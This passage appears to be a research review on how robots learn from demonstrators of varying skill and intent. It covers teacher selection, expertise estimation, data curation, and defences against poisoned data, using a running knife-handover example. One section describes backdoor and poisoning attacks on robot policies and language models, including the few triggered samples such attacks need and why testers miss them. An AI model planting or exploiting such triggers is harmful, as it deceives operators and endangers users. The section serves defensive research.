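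Their algorithm estimates how accurate the robot's beliefs would be after one more answer from each available teacher, and then asks the teacher with the highest estimate. They tested it in a simulation in which 21 teachers, with $\beta$ spread evenly from 0 to 4, compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. A recommendation program took the robot's place and asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. It learned the weights of the three features more accurately than programs that always asked the most reliable teacher, picked teachers at random, or always asked one with $\beta = 1$. As it learned, it moved from teachers with high $\beta$ to teachers with lower $\beta$.

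The result assumes that people's mistakes follow the choice rule, so that they err more often when options are close in value. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the rule leaves out systematic biases. For example, if the child picks the floor because dropping things is funny, the answers reflect the child's sense of humour rather than how dangerous a dropped knife is.

The robot also needs an accurate estimate of $\beta$, because misjudging the teacher by a factor of two can reverse its decision. When the child picks the table 62 percent of the time, the robot learns only that $\beta$ times the gap is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap is 5 and the robot should attempt the handover, but if $\beta$ is 0.05, the gap is 10 and it should use the table.

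### Deciding when to ask as well as whom

Every question takes time that the robot could have spent on its work. Freedman and colleagues included this trade-off in the Hidden Utility Bandit, named after a standard problem about which of several slot machines to play. At each step, an agent either takes one of several options or asks a teacher a question. An option produces one of a set of items, with probabilities that the agent doesn't know. The agent sees the item but not the utility it receives from it. A question carries a penalty and returns one teacher's comparison of a random pair of items. The agent aims to collect as much utility as possible over time, with later utility counting for less.

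For the household robot, the options could be ways of delivering a knife, and the items could be a knife in the hand, on the table or on the floor. The robot can see where the knife ended up but has to ask people how much each item matters.

In Active Teacher Selection, the researchers' method for solving the problem, the agent keeps a probability for each possible set of utilities and for each option's chances of producing each item. Before acting, it simulates many sequences of future actions and answers, then picks the action that leads to the most utility on average. It asks a question only when the answer is likely to improve its later choices enough to be worth asking. The algorithm by Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, looks only one question ahead and has no task besides asking questions.

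In the main experiment, a program each day either recommended one of three conferences to a student or asked one of three professors which kind of paper was more relevant. The professors had $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The researchers ran each of 20 versions of the problem 25 times, for 1,000 steps per run. Active Teacher Selection earned the most utility and learned the most accurate relevance scores. It recommended the best conference about twice as often as a program that picked conferences at random.

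The other baselines asked questions during the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then kept using what they had learned, as in most language-model training. They also found the best conference, but less efficiently. However, the researchers had them consult the professor with $\beta = 0.01$, who would be right only 52 percent of the time even on the widest relevance gap in the paper's example, which is 7. So the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of flexible timing from the benefit of access to a competent professor.

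A comparison between versions of the method is more convincing. A version of the program that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time usually failed to identify the best conference. Choosing the teacher clearly mattered here, but it was almost certain to, because one professor was excellent and the other two were nearly useless.

The researchers also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory PCR test. They set $\beta$ at 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 from published accuracy figures, and based the costs on prices of \$1.20, \$42 and \$62. Active Teacher Selection identified the better of two vaccines without running many tests. A program that gave out vaccines at random earned slightly more utility because it never paid for a test, but it also never learned which vaccine was better. Programs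 that tested on a fixed schedule found the better vaccine but overspent on tests.

The method normally takes each teacher's $\beta$ as given, but Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from a pair of options whose order is already known. If a teacher picks the worse option with frequency $P$, then

$$\beta \times \text{gap} = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

A teacher who is wrong 20 percent of the time gets 1.39, and one who is wrong 40 percent of the time gets 0.41. The gap is the same for both, so the first teacher's $\beta$ is about 3.4 times the second's, even if the gap is unknown. In a simulated check with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell the two teachers apart but too large to show how unreliable the worse one is.

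Ranking people by reliability can also be unfair. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of $\beta$ might correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the system would stop asking some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly a system distributes its questions. In the kitchen, a visitor who struggles with the language of the questions would look unreliable even if he understood knives well. The method also assumes that all teachers share one utility function and differ only in how accurately they report it, so it would treat a disagreement about values as error.

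### Estimating skill from recordings alone

Often a robot has no teacher to ask, because the teachers recorded their demonstrations long ago. If the recordings show who made them, software can look for signs of skill in all of a teacher's demonstrations together or in each one separately. Scoring demonstrations separately raises additional problems, though.

The method that established this approach in imitation learning is ILEED, by Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It adapts a technique that researchers have used since the 1970s to estimate the error rates of people who label data. ILEED assumes that each demonstrator mixes the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with random choice:

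$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i(s)$ is the expertise of person $i$ in situation $s$, from 0 for random choice to 1 for ideal behaviour. For continuous movements, lower expertise means a wider spread around the ideal movement. Expertise depends on how well a person's skills match those the situation requires, so one demonstrator can be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. Training adjusts the policy and all expertise levels together to make the recordings as probable as possible. If every expertise level is fixed at 1, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

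Suppose the child recorded 80 knife handovers, 24 of them with the knife the wrong way round, and the owner recorded 20 without a mistake. A robot trained by behaviour cloning would offer the blade in 24 percent of handovers. ILEED fits the data best with an ideal policy that always offers the handle, an expertise of 1 for the owner and an expertise of 0.4 for the child. With that expertise, the child offers the handle $0.4 + 0.6/2 = 70$ percent of the time. The robot therefore learns to always offer the handle, even though the child made most of the recordings.

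Beliaev and colleagues tested the method on human demonstrations for robot arms, on chess endgames and on simulated grid worlds. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 percent on average and up to 60 percent. The resulting policy could outperform the best individual demonstrator because it can learn from different people in different situations.

ILEED's weak point is its assumption that poor teachers act randomly, because the visitor offers the blade every time. If he made 20 of 100 recordings and the others always offered the handle, ILEED would still learn to offer the handle, and would give the visitor an expertise of 0. The policy would be right, but the expertise estimate would wrongly describe him as choosing at random, which would mean offering the handle half the time. If he made 60 of the recordings, the best fit would reverse, so ILEED would learn to offer the blade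 and give the careful owner an expertise of 0. When a bad teacher makes the same mistake every time, ILEED in effect learns whichever action appears in the most recordings, so it fails once that teacher has made most of them.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the idea to inferring a reward function instead of copying actions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to handle consistent faults. Its method, LEOS-IL, treats each person's recordings as a mixture of good and bad actions, in proportions that vary from person to person. The method allows the bad actions to follow a pattern but assumes that the pattern is the same for everyone, so it would treat the child's fumbles and the visitor's blades as the same kind of fault.

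LEOS-IL begins by training a network to predict which teacher made each recording. If some teachers are better than others, the good teachers' typical actions will differ from the bad teachers', and the network's predictions will reveal the difference. The software uses these predictions to score every action, re-estimates each teacher's skill as the share of their actions that score well, and repeats the process. The robot then practises, using the scores as its reward, while the software keeps refining them.

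From the recordings alone, a robot can learn that there are two kinds of handover, and that the owner favours one and the visitor the other, but not which kind is good. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge at least one example, and that judgement determines which of the other examples are good. They report that their method outperformed competing methods on standard movement-control tasks, even when only 5 to 15 percent of each demonstrator's behaviour was good, and that it did nearly as well as methods trained only on the good portion.

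### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| SGIM-ACTS (Nguyen and Oudeyer) | How to measure success; the cost of each strategy; teachers who respond to requests | Who helps most with which outcomes |
| One-step teacher selection (Barnett and colleagues) | Each teacher's $\beta$; relevant features of the options; one reward function shared by all | How much each feature matters |
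| Active Teacher Selection (Freedman and colleagues) | Each teacher's cost and $\beta$, or a pair of options in known order; one utility function shared by all | Utilities, and what each option tends to produce |
| ILEED (Beliaev and colleagues) | Who made each recording; mistakes that are random | The ideal policy, and each person's skill by situation |
| LEOS-IL (Pan and colleagues) | Who made each recording; teachers of unequal skill; at least one expert judgement; a chance to practise | A score for every action, and each person's overall skill |

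Each method judges performance by a measure of success, a shared reward function, what most of the recordings show or an expert's verdict. A teacher can be skilled by any of these standards without having good aims.

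## Removing poor and malicious demonstrations

Designers often can't choose a robot's teachers, because the recordings already exist and may not show who made them. They can still score each recording and discard the worst before training, a step roboticists call curation. In the knife example, good curation would remove the visitor's 20 blade-first handovers and keep the 80 handle-first ones.

Discarding data has a cost. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, approximate the error of a policy trained on the best $k$ recordings as

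$$\mathcal{E}(k) \approx \sigma^2(k) + \frac{C\,d}{k\,T}$$

Here $\sigma^2(k)$ is how much the actions in the remaining recordings vary in the same situation, $d$ is the complexity of the policy, $T$ is the length of a recording and $C$ is a constant. Removing erratic recordings shrinks the first term, but halving the number of recordings doubles the second. Curation therefore helps most when the worst recordings are very bad. Removing recordings can also lower $\sigma^2$ when the ones left consistently show the wrong action. If the visitor had made 80 of the 100 recordings, discarding the owner's would lower $\sigma^2$ too.

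### Smoothness and frequency scores

Skilled people tend to move smoothly, while beginners hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves. Kulkarni and colleagues use this to score recordings before anyone trains a policy. One of their two scores, spectral arc length, comes from research on patients recovering movement:

1. The software takes the speed of the robot's hand at each moment of the recording.
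2. A Fourier transform splits the speed signal into slow and fast oscillations.
3. The software plots the logarithm of each oscillation's strength against its frequency.
4. It measures the length of the resulting curve and puts a minus sign in front. Jerky movement makes the curve longer, so the score falls.

Their other score, trajectory-envelope distance, splits the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes. It then fits a simple curve to each piece and measures how far the real path strays from that curve. Splitting the recording reduces the penalty for sudden changes that the task requires, such as the one when the gripper meets the knife.

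On a simulated two-arm task, a policy trained on the 50 recordings with the best spectral scores succeeded 55 percent of the time, against 39 percent for one trained on all 300. In a block-pushing task on a physical arm, a policy trained on the 100 best of 200 recordings by envelope distance succeeded 88 percent of the time, against 68 percent for the full set and an average of 59 percent for random sets of 100. In a pick-and-place task with cleaner recordings, the best half by envelope distance only matched the full set, at 76 percent, and the best half by spectral arc length did worse, at 68 percent.

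Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose an even simpler score. They apply a Fourier transform to the position of the robot's hand along each of three axes, square the strength of every frequency and add up the results:

$$W = \sum_{\text{axes}} \sum_{\Omega} |X(\Omega)|^2$$

$W$ sums over all frequencies, so it does not isolate the fast, erratic movement that a high score is supposed to indicate. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, this sum equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. Unless the software corrects for this, $W$ penalises recordings that are slow or far from the origin of the robot's coordinates, even if they are smooth. The score may work partly because beginners tend to be slow.

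In the researchers' tests across eight simulated conditions, discarding the half of the recordings that the software ranked lowest raised the average success rate from 58 to 74 percent, about the same as selecting recordings by human quality labels (72 percent). The software ranked a dataset in 10 seconds, while two competing methods took five or six hours. The team also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot arm to open a microwave, and used each person's recordings to fine-tune a VLA. Removing 40 percent of the recordings with the software raised average success from 15 to 38 percent, though for one participant it rose only from 10 to 15 percent.

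Neither team claims that smooth recordings are correct. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed failed attempts, and Sojib and colleagues deliberately ignore whether the task succeeded. In the kitchen, filtering by smoothness could make the data worse. Suppose the child made 40 of the 80 handle-first recordings, all jerky, while the visitor's 20 blade-first recordings are smooth. Discarding the 40 jerkiest recordings would raise the blade-first share from 20 to 33 percent.

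Designers can also repair clumsy recordings instead of discarding them. Sagheb and Losey's method treats every action within a chosen radius of the recorded one as something the teacher might have meant, then looks for a simple policy that stays within that radius. The radius can be small for experts but should be larger for beginners. This could smooth out the child's wobbly handovers, but a radius large enough to turn the visitor's knife around could also turn the owner's.

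### Influence functions

Smoothness scores judge a recording by how it looks. Influence functions estimate what it does to the trained policy. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the policy without that recording and compare the results, but that would take as many training runs as there are recordings. An influence function approximates the answer from a single trained policy:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

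$\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the policy's error on a training example $z$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is its error on a small validation set of good demonstrations. The gradients $\nabla$ describe how each error changes with the network's parameters, and $H$ corrects for the curvature of the training error. If the result is negative, giving the example more weight would reduce the error on the good demonstrations.

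Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, adapted this to robots in a method called QoQ. They drop $H$, which is too expensive to compute for large networks, and proceed as follows:

1. Designers train a policy on all the recordings and set aside a few successful demonstrations, usually 10 to 20, as the validation set.
2. For each recorded moment, the software computes the gradient $g(s,a)$ of the log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, and scales it to length one.
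3. It compares this gradient with the one from every moment in the validation set and keeps the closest match:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\,\in\,\text{validation}} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

4. It averages the scores over each recording and keeps the recordings with the highest averages.

By taking the closest match, the software judges a recorded grasp only against other grasps, not against every part of the task. Averaging over whole recordings prevents it from keeping hundreds of nearly identical grasps and nothing else.

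For example, a policy might have a single parameter, and raising it might make a handle-first handover more likely. The scaled gradient is then $+1$ for every handle-first recording and $-1$ for every blade-first one. If the owner's handovers are the validation set, the owner's handle-first recordings score $1 \times 1 = 1$ and the visitor's blade-first recordings score $1 \times (-1) = -1$. If the visitor's handovers are the validation set, the scores swap.

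Lee and colleagues report that QoQ improved success rates over the best competing method by up to 23.2 percentage points in simulation and 30.0 on a real robot. In the simulated task, an arm had to put a drink can in the right bin after training on a selection from 100 successful and 100 failed recordings. It succeeded 99.2 percent of the time with QoQ's selection and 76.0 percent with the best competitor's. The real arm had to grasp a banana, with 60 successful and 40 failed recordings to select from, and the success rates were 86.7 and 56.7 percent. The real-robot figures come from only three runs, between which the competitor's results varied a lot (a standard deviation of 17.6 points). The researchers also set the number of recordings to keep to the true number of successes, which designers would not normally know. They recommend trying several selection sizes.

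QoQ can also select relevant demonstrations. The researchers gave it 80 recordings of an arm moving peaches, mangoes, snacks and gum, and 10 vetted recordings with a banana. A policy trained on the half QoQ selected moved the banana successfully 93.3 percent of the time.

Averaging could be a weakness with knives, where only a few moments matter. If 95 of 100 moments in a blade-first recording match the owner's and score 0.9, but the five moments when the knife turns score 0, the recording averages 0.855. A perfect recording would average 0.9, and noise could hide a difference that small. In the drink-can task, Lee and colleagues left the reaching movement out of QoQ's validation set because the successful and failed recordings shared it. They list scoring parts of recordings as future work.

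An earlier method, CUPID, scores recordings by how they affect the robot's performance when it acts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents it as a way to trace a robot's successes and failures back to the demonstrations behind them. The robot first has to try the task many times with the policy it learned from uncurated data, which could be dangerous if the task involves a knife. QoQ can use such trials but doesn't need them. When Sojib and colleagues ran CUPID for comparison, policies trained on its selections succeeded 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent without curation. This is weak evidence against CUPID because Sojib and colleagues developed a competing method.

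### Feasibility scores for teachers with other bodies

An excellent recording can still be useless to a robot whose body differs from the teacher's. The crawling robot by Kaipa and colleagues tested each teacher as a whole for this problem, while Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score each recording.

Their software first makes a simulated copy of the robot move at random and trains a network on the results, so that the network can suggest an action for getting from one position to the next. It then places the simulated robot at the start of a recording and has it chase the teacher's positions one by one. A robot that can make the teacher's movements stays close to the recorded path, and one that cannot drifts away. The feasibility score is 1 if the average distance is below a lower limit $d_{\min}$ and 0 if it is above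 an upper limit $d_{\max}$. In between, it falls in a straight line:

$$w_f = 1 - \frac{F - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

where $F$ is the average distance. With limits of 2 and 10 centimetres, a replay that strays by 4 centimetres gets 0.75, so a nearly feasible recording still counts for something.

The software multiplies this by an optimality score, which compares the recording's result with the best result among feasible recordings that began in a similar position. Comparing recordings with similar starts keeps easy attempts, such as those that begin next to the goal, from crowding out hard ones. If the optimality score is 0.5, the recording's total is $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, and the robot trains on it in proportion to that total.

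In one test, an arm with only three working joints had to learn to move an object past an obstacle. Of 1,000 recordings, 10 showed the same arm performing well, 495 showed it performing poorly, and 495 showed an arm with seven joints performing well. Policies trained with the combined score earned more reward than those trained with either score alone, both in simulation and on a physical arm.

In the kitchen, judging demonstrations by feasibility alone would favour the wrong teacher. The robot's gripper can't manage the owner's pinch grip, so a simulator that modelled the slipping knife would give the owner's recordings a low score. The visitor holds the handle, which the robot can do easily. To correct this, someone has to supply the results that go into the optimality score and rate a blade-first handover as bad.

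### An audit of curation scores

Researchers usually test a new score on data they choose themselves, which makes scores hard to compare. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) therefore tests seven common scores on the same simulated task, in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Bedi damaged 40 percent of the recordings in known ways and computed the scores without using information about which ones were damaged.

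In one set of tests the defects were subtle: shaky actions, a tremor, a recording cut off halfway, or a detour. In the other, the arm opened its gripper on the way and dropped the object. Bedi calls this a structural defect, because the recording contains a definite wrong action at a decisive moment.

The table shows how well each score detected the defects, measured as the chance that a random clean recording scores higher than a random damaged one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every damaged recording scored higher than every clean one. The last column shows how often a policy succeeded after training on recordings that the score selected from the set with dropped objects.

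| Score | What it measures | Subtle defects | Dropped object | Policy success, dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Spectral arc length of the speed | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Entropy | Variation in the actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 31% |
| Ensemble | A mix of action statistics | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Isolation forest | How unusual the action statistics are | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Length | Number of steps | 0.63 | 0.50 | 39% |
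| Trajectory alignment | Agreement with the typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from the most similar recordings, including their paths | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48% |

The policy succeeded 36 percent of the time without curation and 63 percent with perfect curation. None of the five scores based only on actions clearly helped. Smoothness scores tended to be better for the recordings in which the arm dropped the object. Only the nearest-neighbour score, which also uses where the arm and object went, clearly improved the policy. By these figures it closed about 45 percent of the gap between no curation and perfect curation, although Bedi writes that it closed a third. Trajectory alignment detected the defect nearly as well but hardly improved the policy, so how well a score detects defects is a poor guide to how much it will improve the policy.

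Shaky movements in a demonstration do less damage to the learned policy than a gripper that opens at the wrong moment and drops the object. The errors from shaking go in both directions and cancel out in training, while the mistimed opening shifts the policy in the same direction every time.

The audit used one simulated task with three training runs per condition, and some differences in the last column could be due to chance. Bedi also acknowledges choosing a defect that action statistics would probably miss, and he didn't test influence functions. Smoothness faced a harder test than it would in its advocates' own use, because Kulkarni and colleagues would have removed recordings with a dropped object before scoring the rest.

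That defence doesn't catch the blade-first knife handover, because the handover completes the task. A nearest-neighbour score might also miss it. The visitor makes the same movement 20 times, so each of his recordings has 19 close neighbours.

### How poisoned demonstrations enter a dataset

Sojib and colleagues limit their score to natural human error and exclude deliberate attempts to fool the robot. A hostile teacher can learn which score the designers use and make harmful recordings that score well.

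Shared datasets are too large for anyone to watch in full, which makes them vulnerable to malicious teachers. An attacker could submit false recordings under a plausible name, attach a misleading instruction to a genuine recording, or change files after someone has checked them. They could also publish a ready-made model that already contains the harmful behaviour. If a robot keeps learning from its users after it is sold, those users can teach it harmful behaviour, as Twitter users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

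Some poisoning makes a robot perform worse overall, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the robot behaves normally until a cue appears, such as a particular object on the table or a phrase in an instruction, and then does what the attacker chose. Testers who don't know the cue are unlikely to come across it.

A hidden trigger also needs few recordings. If only 50 recordings in a million contain the cue, those 50 are all the evidence the robot has about what to do when the cue appears. Souly and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish at a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters.

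Researchers have planted triggers in VLAs too. *BadVLA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its trigger worked nearly every time and barely changed performance on normal tasks, but it assumes an attacker who controls the training process. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025) reports a success rate close to 100 percent for an attack that needs only poisoned training data and uses an ordinary object as the trigger. Both papers relied mainly on simulated tasks. They show that such attacks are possible, but nobody appears to have documented one in a public robot dataset.

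### A defence that salvages parts of recordings

An attacker may alter only part of a demonstration, so a defence that discards the whole demonstration also loses the usable parts. Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, proposed a defence that keeps those parts, but it requires a set of demonstrations guaranteed to be clean.

1. The software cuts every recording, clean or doubtful, into two or three equal parts.
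2. It compares each doubtful part with the matching clean parts in two ways. One is how far they share the same situations and actions. The other is the Fréchet distance, which is the shortest lead that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back.
3. A classifier, trained on examples of both kinds, uses the two measures to accept or reject the part.
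4. The software reverses a rejection if the recording earned nearly as much reward as the clean ones, since it may show a new and equally good way to do the task.
5. It trains a separate small policy for each stage of the task, using the clean parts and the accepted ones, and links these policies together.

Dasgupta, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tested this on LunarLander, a simple computer game about landing a spacecraft. He altered 30, 60 or 90 percent of 1,000 recordings, and 30, 60 or 90 percent of the actions in each altered recording. Without the defence, the learner scored about 270 points when 30 percent of recordings were altered, but as low as $-549$ when 90 percent were. With the defence, it scored between about 255 and 277 in every case.

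The learner's performance probably came mostly from the clean demonstrations. In the tests with two parts, the learner scored exactly 268.76 whenever the classifier rejected both, presumably because it had only the clean demonstrations left to learn from. When heavily altered recordings still had a half worth keeping, the learner scored between 261 and 277, so keeping those halves changed the score by less than 10 points in either direction. Keeping them might matter more if clean demonstrations were scarce.

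The classifier was right about 70 to 75 percent of the time and wrongly accepted fewer than 10 percent of the altered recordings. Dasgupta warns that an attacker who knew about the classifier could design recordings to get past it. The method also assumes that clean demonstrations resemble one another, but there may be several good ways to hand over a knife. It also needs a reward for each recording, which is harder to get for kitchen tasks than for games.

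### When most teachers are honest

Designers without a clean set of demonstrations can ask people to rate the recordings and hope that most of the raters are honest. Suppose ten teachers rate a recording of a blade-first handover from 0 to 10, and the designers keep any recording with an overall rating of at least 4. Honest teachers give this one a 2, while hostile teachers give it a 10 because they want the robot to learn it.

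| Hostile teachers | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 10 |

With three hostile teachers, the mean rises above 4 and the designers keep the recording. The median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth ratings in order, stays at 2, so designers who used it would discard the recording. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the hostile ratings are, so it would be the same if the scale went up to 1,000. With six hostile teachers, both averages fail, and the median is now further from the honest rating than the mean is.

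A better way of averaging the ratings would not solve this. Six ratings of 10 and four of 2 could come from six hostile teachers and four honest ones, or from six honest teachers who consider the handover excellent and four hostile ones who want to suppress it. Any rule that uses only the ratings must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Many curation methods depend on an honest majority without checking for one. Sojib and colleagues list several that assume most recordings are good. ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's expertise, has the same limitation when bad teachers all make the same mistake. One person can also fake a majority, for example by using six accounts against four honest people. A hidden trigger can get past these methods even when most teachers are honest, because no honest teacher recorded what to do when the cue appears.

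### Using a small trusted set

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied what can still be learned when most of the data is bad. They first use an algorithm to produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They then use a small amount of trusted data to choose among them.

The ten teachers show why the list can be short. If at least four are honest and roughly agree, the right answer has at least four supporters. Ten people can form at most two separate groups of that size, so there are at most two answers to consider, here a rating of 2 and a rating of 10. The hostile teachers can choose which wrong answer to promote, but they can't add a third candidate. If only two of the ten were honest, there could be up to five candidates. In general, with an honest share of $\alpha$, there are at most $1/\alpha$ candidates.

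The owner can now rate the handover personally. A rating of 2 or 3 identifies the honest group, and the designers can then use that group's ratings of thousands of other recordings. The trusted set can be small because it is only needed to choose between a few candidates. If each trusted rating independently had a 10 percent chance of pointing to the wrong group, the majority of three ratings would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time.

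Real demonstrations don't fall into such neat groups. The paper handles this by looking for answers that fit a large enough part of the data well, and its guarantees weaken as the share of honest demonstrations shrinks or honest people disagree more. Designers also need a lower limit for that share in advance. The results are theorems about statistical estimation and were not tested on robots.

Robot researchers use similar arrangements in practice. QoQ relies on 10 to 20 vetted demonstrations, *Divide and Repair* on a clean set, and LEOS-IL, the method by Pan and colleagues, on at least one expert judgement. QoQ seems the most practical for a large dataset because it needs neither a reward nor labels for the other recordings. But Lee and colleagues tested it on failed attempts, not against attackers, and it offers no mathematical guarantee.

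A trusted set can only separate groups whose demonstrations differ in the situations it covers. If the owner vets ten handovers to adults, and a hostile teacher offers the blade end only to children, his handovers to adults may match the vetted ones. Designers should choose vetted examples that cover the situations where a mistake would do the most harm, including handovers to a child. They can't do this for a hidden trigger, because they don't know what cue activates it.

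To remove bad demonstrations, designers need to know where the data came from. Records should include who made each demonstration, on which robot and when, along with a digital fingerprint to reveal any later changes to the file. Designers could then count people instead of accounts and limit how much any one person contributes. If they caught someone submitting a harmful demonstration after fifty faultless ones, they could remove everything that person had submitted.

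The vetted examples need the most protection. If the visitor records the ten trusted handovers, QoQ will rank his blade-first recordings highest and discard the owner's.

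## Judging whether a teacher's aims are good

A skilled teacher of a harmful act scores well on any measure that ignores the harm. The visitor, for example, may hand over the knife blade first only to protect his own fingers. SGIM-ACTS, the algorithm that tracks how much each teacher helps, would still rate him highly if designers defined success as delivering the knife.

Designers can add the harms they foresee to the measure. To avoid other harms, the robot needs some evidence of what its teachers are trying to do, or of how their actions affect other people.

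### Copying people who want the same things

A diner facing an unfamiliar menu may order whatever a friend with similar tastes orders. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, propose that people often choose whom to copy in this way. The learner watches several people, infers a reward function that would explain each person's choices, and copies the person whose reward function is closest to the learner's own. In symbols, the learner copies teacher

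$$j^* = \arg\min_j\ \text{distance}(R_{\text{own}}, \hat{R}_j)$$

where $\hat{R}_j$ is the reward function the learner has inferred for teacher $j$.

The researchers tested the idea on 150 adults in an online game. Participants moved a figure around a grid to collect one coloured gem per level, and lost a point for every step. Each participant had one of two sets of gem values. Before each turn, the participant watched simulated agents play. One agent had the same gem values as the participant, and another had the other set. Both always took the best route for their own values. The researchers then checked which agent's path the participant's path resembled more.

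After two practice levels with everything visible, 72 of the participants played two levels in which they knew each gem's value but could see only which way the agents went, not where the gems were. In both levels, 63 of the 72 followed the agent that shared their values. The next two levels contained new gems of unknown value, and 50 participants still followed that agent in the first and 55 in the second. They apparently assumed that an agent who shared their tastes in familiar gems would also share their tastes in unfamiliar ones.

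The other 78 participants faced a harder inference. They watched two new agents choose among new gems, and one made the same choices as the original agent that shared the participant's values. The original agents then left. In the next level, 52 of the 78 copied the new agent that had made those matching choices, but in the last level only 41 did, which is no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they had not yet tried. But when asked to explain their choices, only 16 of the 78 mentioned reasoning from the old agents to the new ones, and 53 people across the whole experiment mentioned choosing at random. The evidence that people copy those who share their goals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they use what they know about familiar agents to decide which strangers to copy. Participants may also have thought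 that one agent was simply better at the game. The instructions told them otherwise, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not rule this out.

Nobody has yet shown that this works as a safeguard on a robot. It finds teachers whose aims match the robot's, so the robot's own aims must already be good. A robot rewarded only for fast delivery would pick the visitor. Shared tastes in one matter may also not extend to another. The visitor could agree with the owner about where the plates go and still be careless with knives. Participants in the game could group agents only by the agents' choices, but a robot's camera would also show skin colour, age and dress, and the robot might group people by those.

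### Learning who misleads

A robot can also keep track of whether a person's advice turns out to be true. Children learn to do this during their preschool years. In a study by Vanderbilt and colleagues, 90 children aged three, four and five watched a video of one adult advising another about which of two boxes held a sticker. Some advisers were helpers, who always pointed to the right box, and others were tricksters, who always pointed to the wrong one. The same adviser then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds distinguished the helpers from the tricksters.

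In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) put a humanoid robot through the same test. The robot recognises each adviser's face and keeps a separate record of where that person pointed and where the sticker was. From the record it builds a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of what the adviser believes, where the adviser points, what the robot believes, and where the robot looks.

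The researchers gave the robot two settings for interpreting bad advice. In the first, it assumed that someone who pointed to the wrong box believed the sticker was there. In the second, it assumed that the person knew the right box and pointed elsewhere on purpose. The researchers report that the robot behaved like the younger children in the first setting and like the five-year-olds in the second.

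The robot measures trust by assuming that the sticker is in a particular box and calculating how likely the adviser is to point there. It then rescales that probability to run from −1 for a complete trickster to +1 for a complete helper.

A small example shows how such a record turns into an expectation. Suppose the visitor has told the robot five times which of two drawers holds the bread knife, and he was right once. Let $r$ be his reliability, the chance that any one answer is right. If the robot starts out treating every value of $r$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the five answers change its belief to

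$$p(r \mid \text{1 right, 4 wrong}) = 30\,r\,(1-r)^4$$

and the expected reliability is

$$\frac{1+1}{5+2} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

Vinanzi and colleagues use the plain proportion instead, which here is 1/5. The two estimates converge as answers accumulate but can differ a lot early on. After a single correct answer, the plain proportion is 1, or complete trust, while the Bayesian estimate is 2/3.

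Five answers are also too few to show that the visitor is lying. Someone guessing between the drawers would have about a 19 percent chance of getting at most one of five right. If the visitor were right only 10 times in 50, guessing would be a very poor explanation, since a guesser would do that badly less than once in 10,000 times. Even then, he might have misremembered which drawer is which. In its more mature setting, the robot records all wrong advice as deception. This suits a game in which the adviser knows the answer, but it would be unfair to a forgetful visitor.

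When the robot meets a stranger, it forms a first impression from a sample of its memories of other people. The researchers wanted betrayals to count for more than routine events, so they gave each memory an importance of

$$v = \frac{|I - H|}{\Delta t + 1}$$

where $I$ is how surprising the event was, $H$ is how surprising that person's behaviour is on average, and $\Delta t$ is the memory's age. The robot copies the most important memories two or three times and leaves out any with an importance of 0.005 or less.

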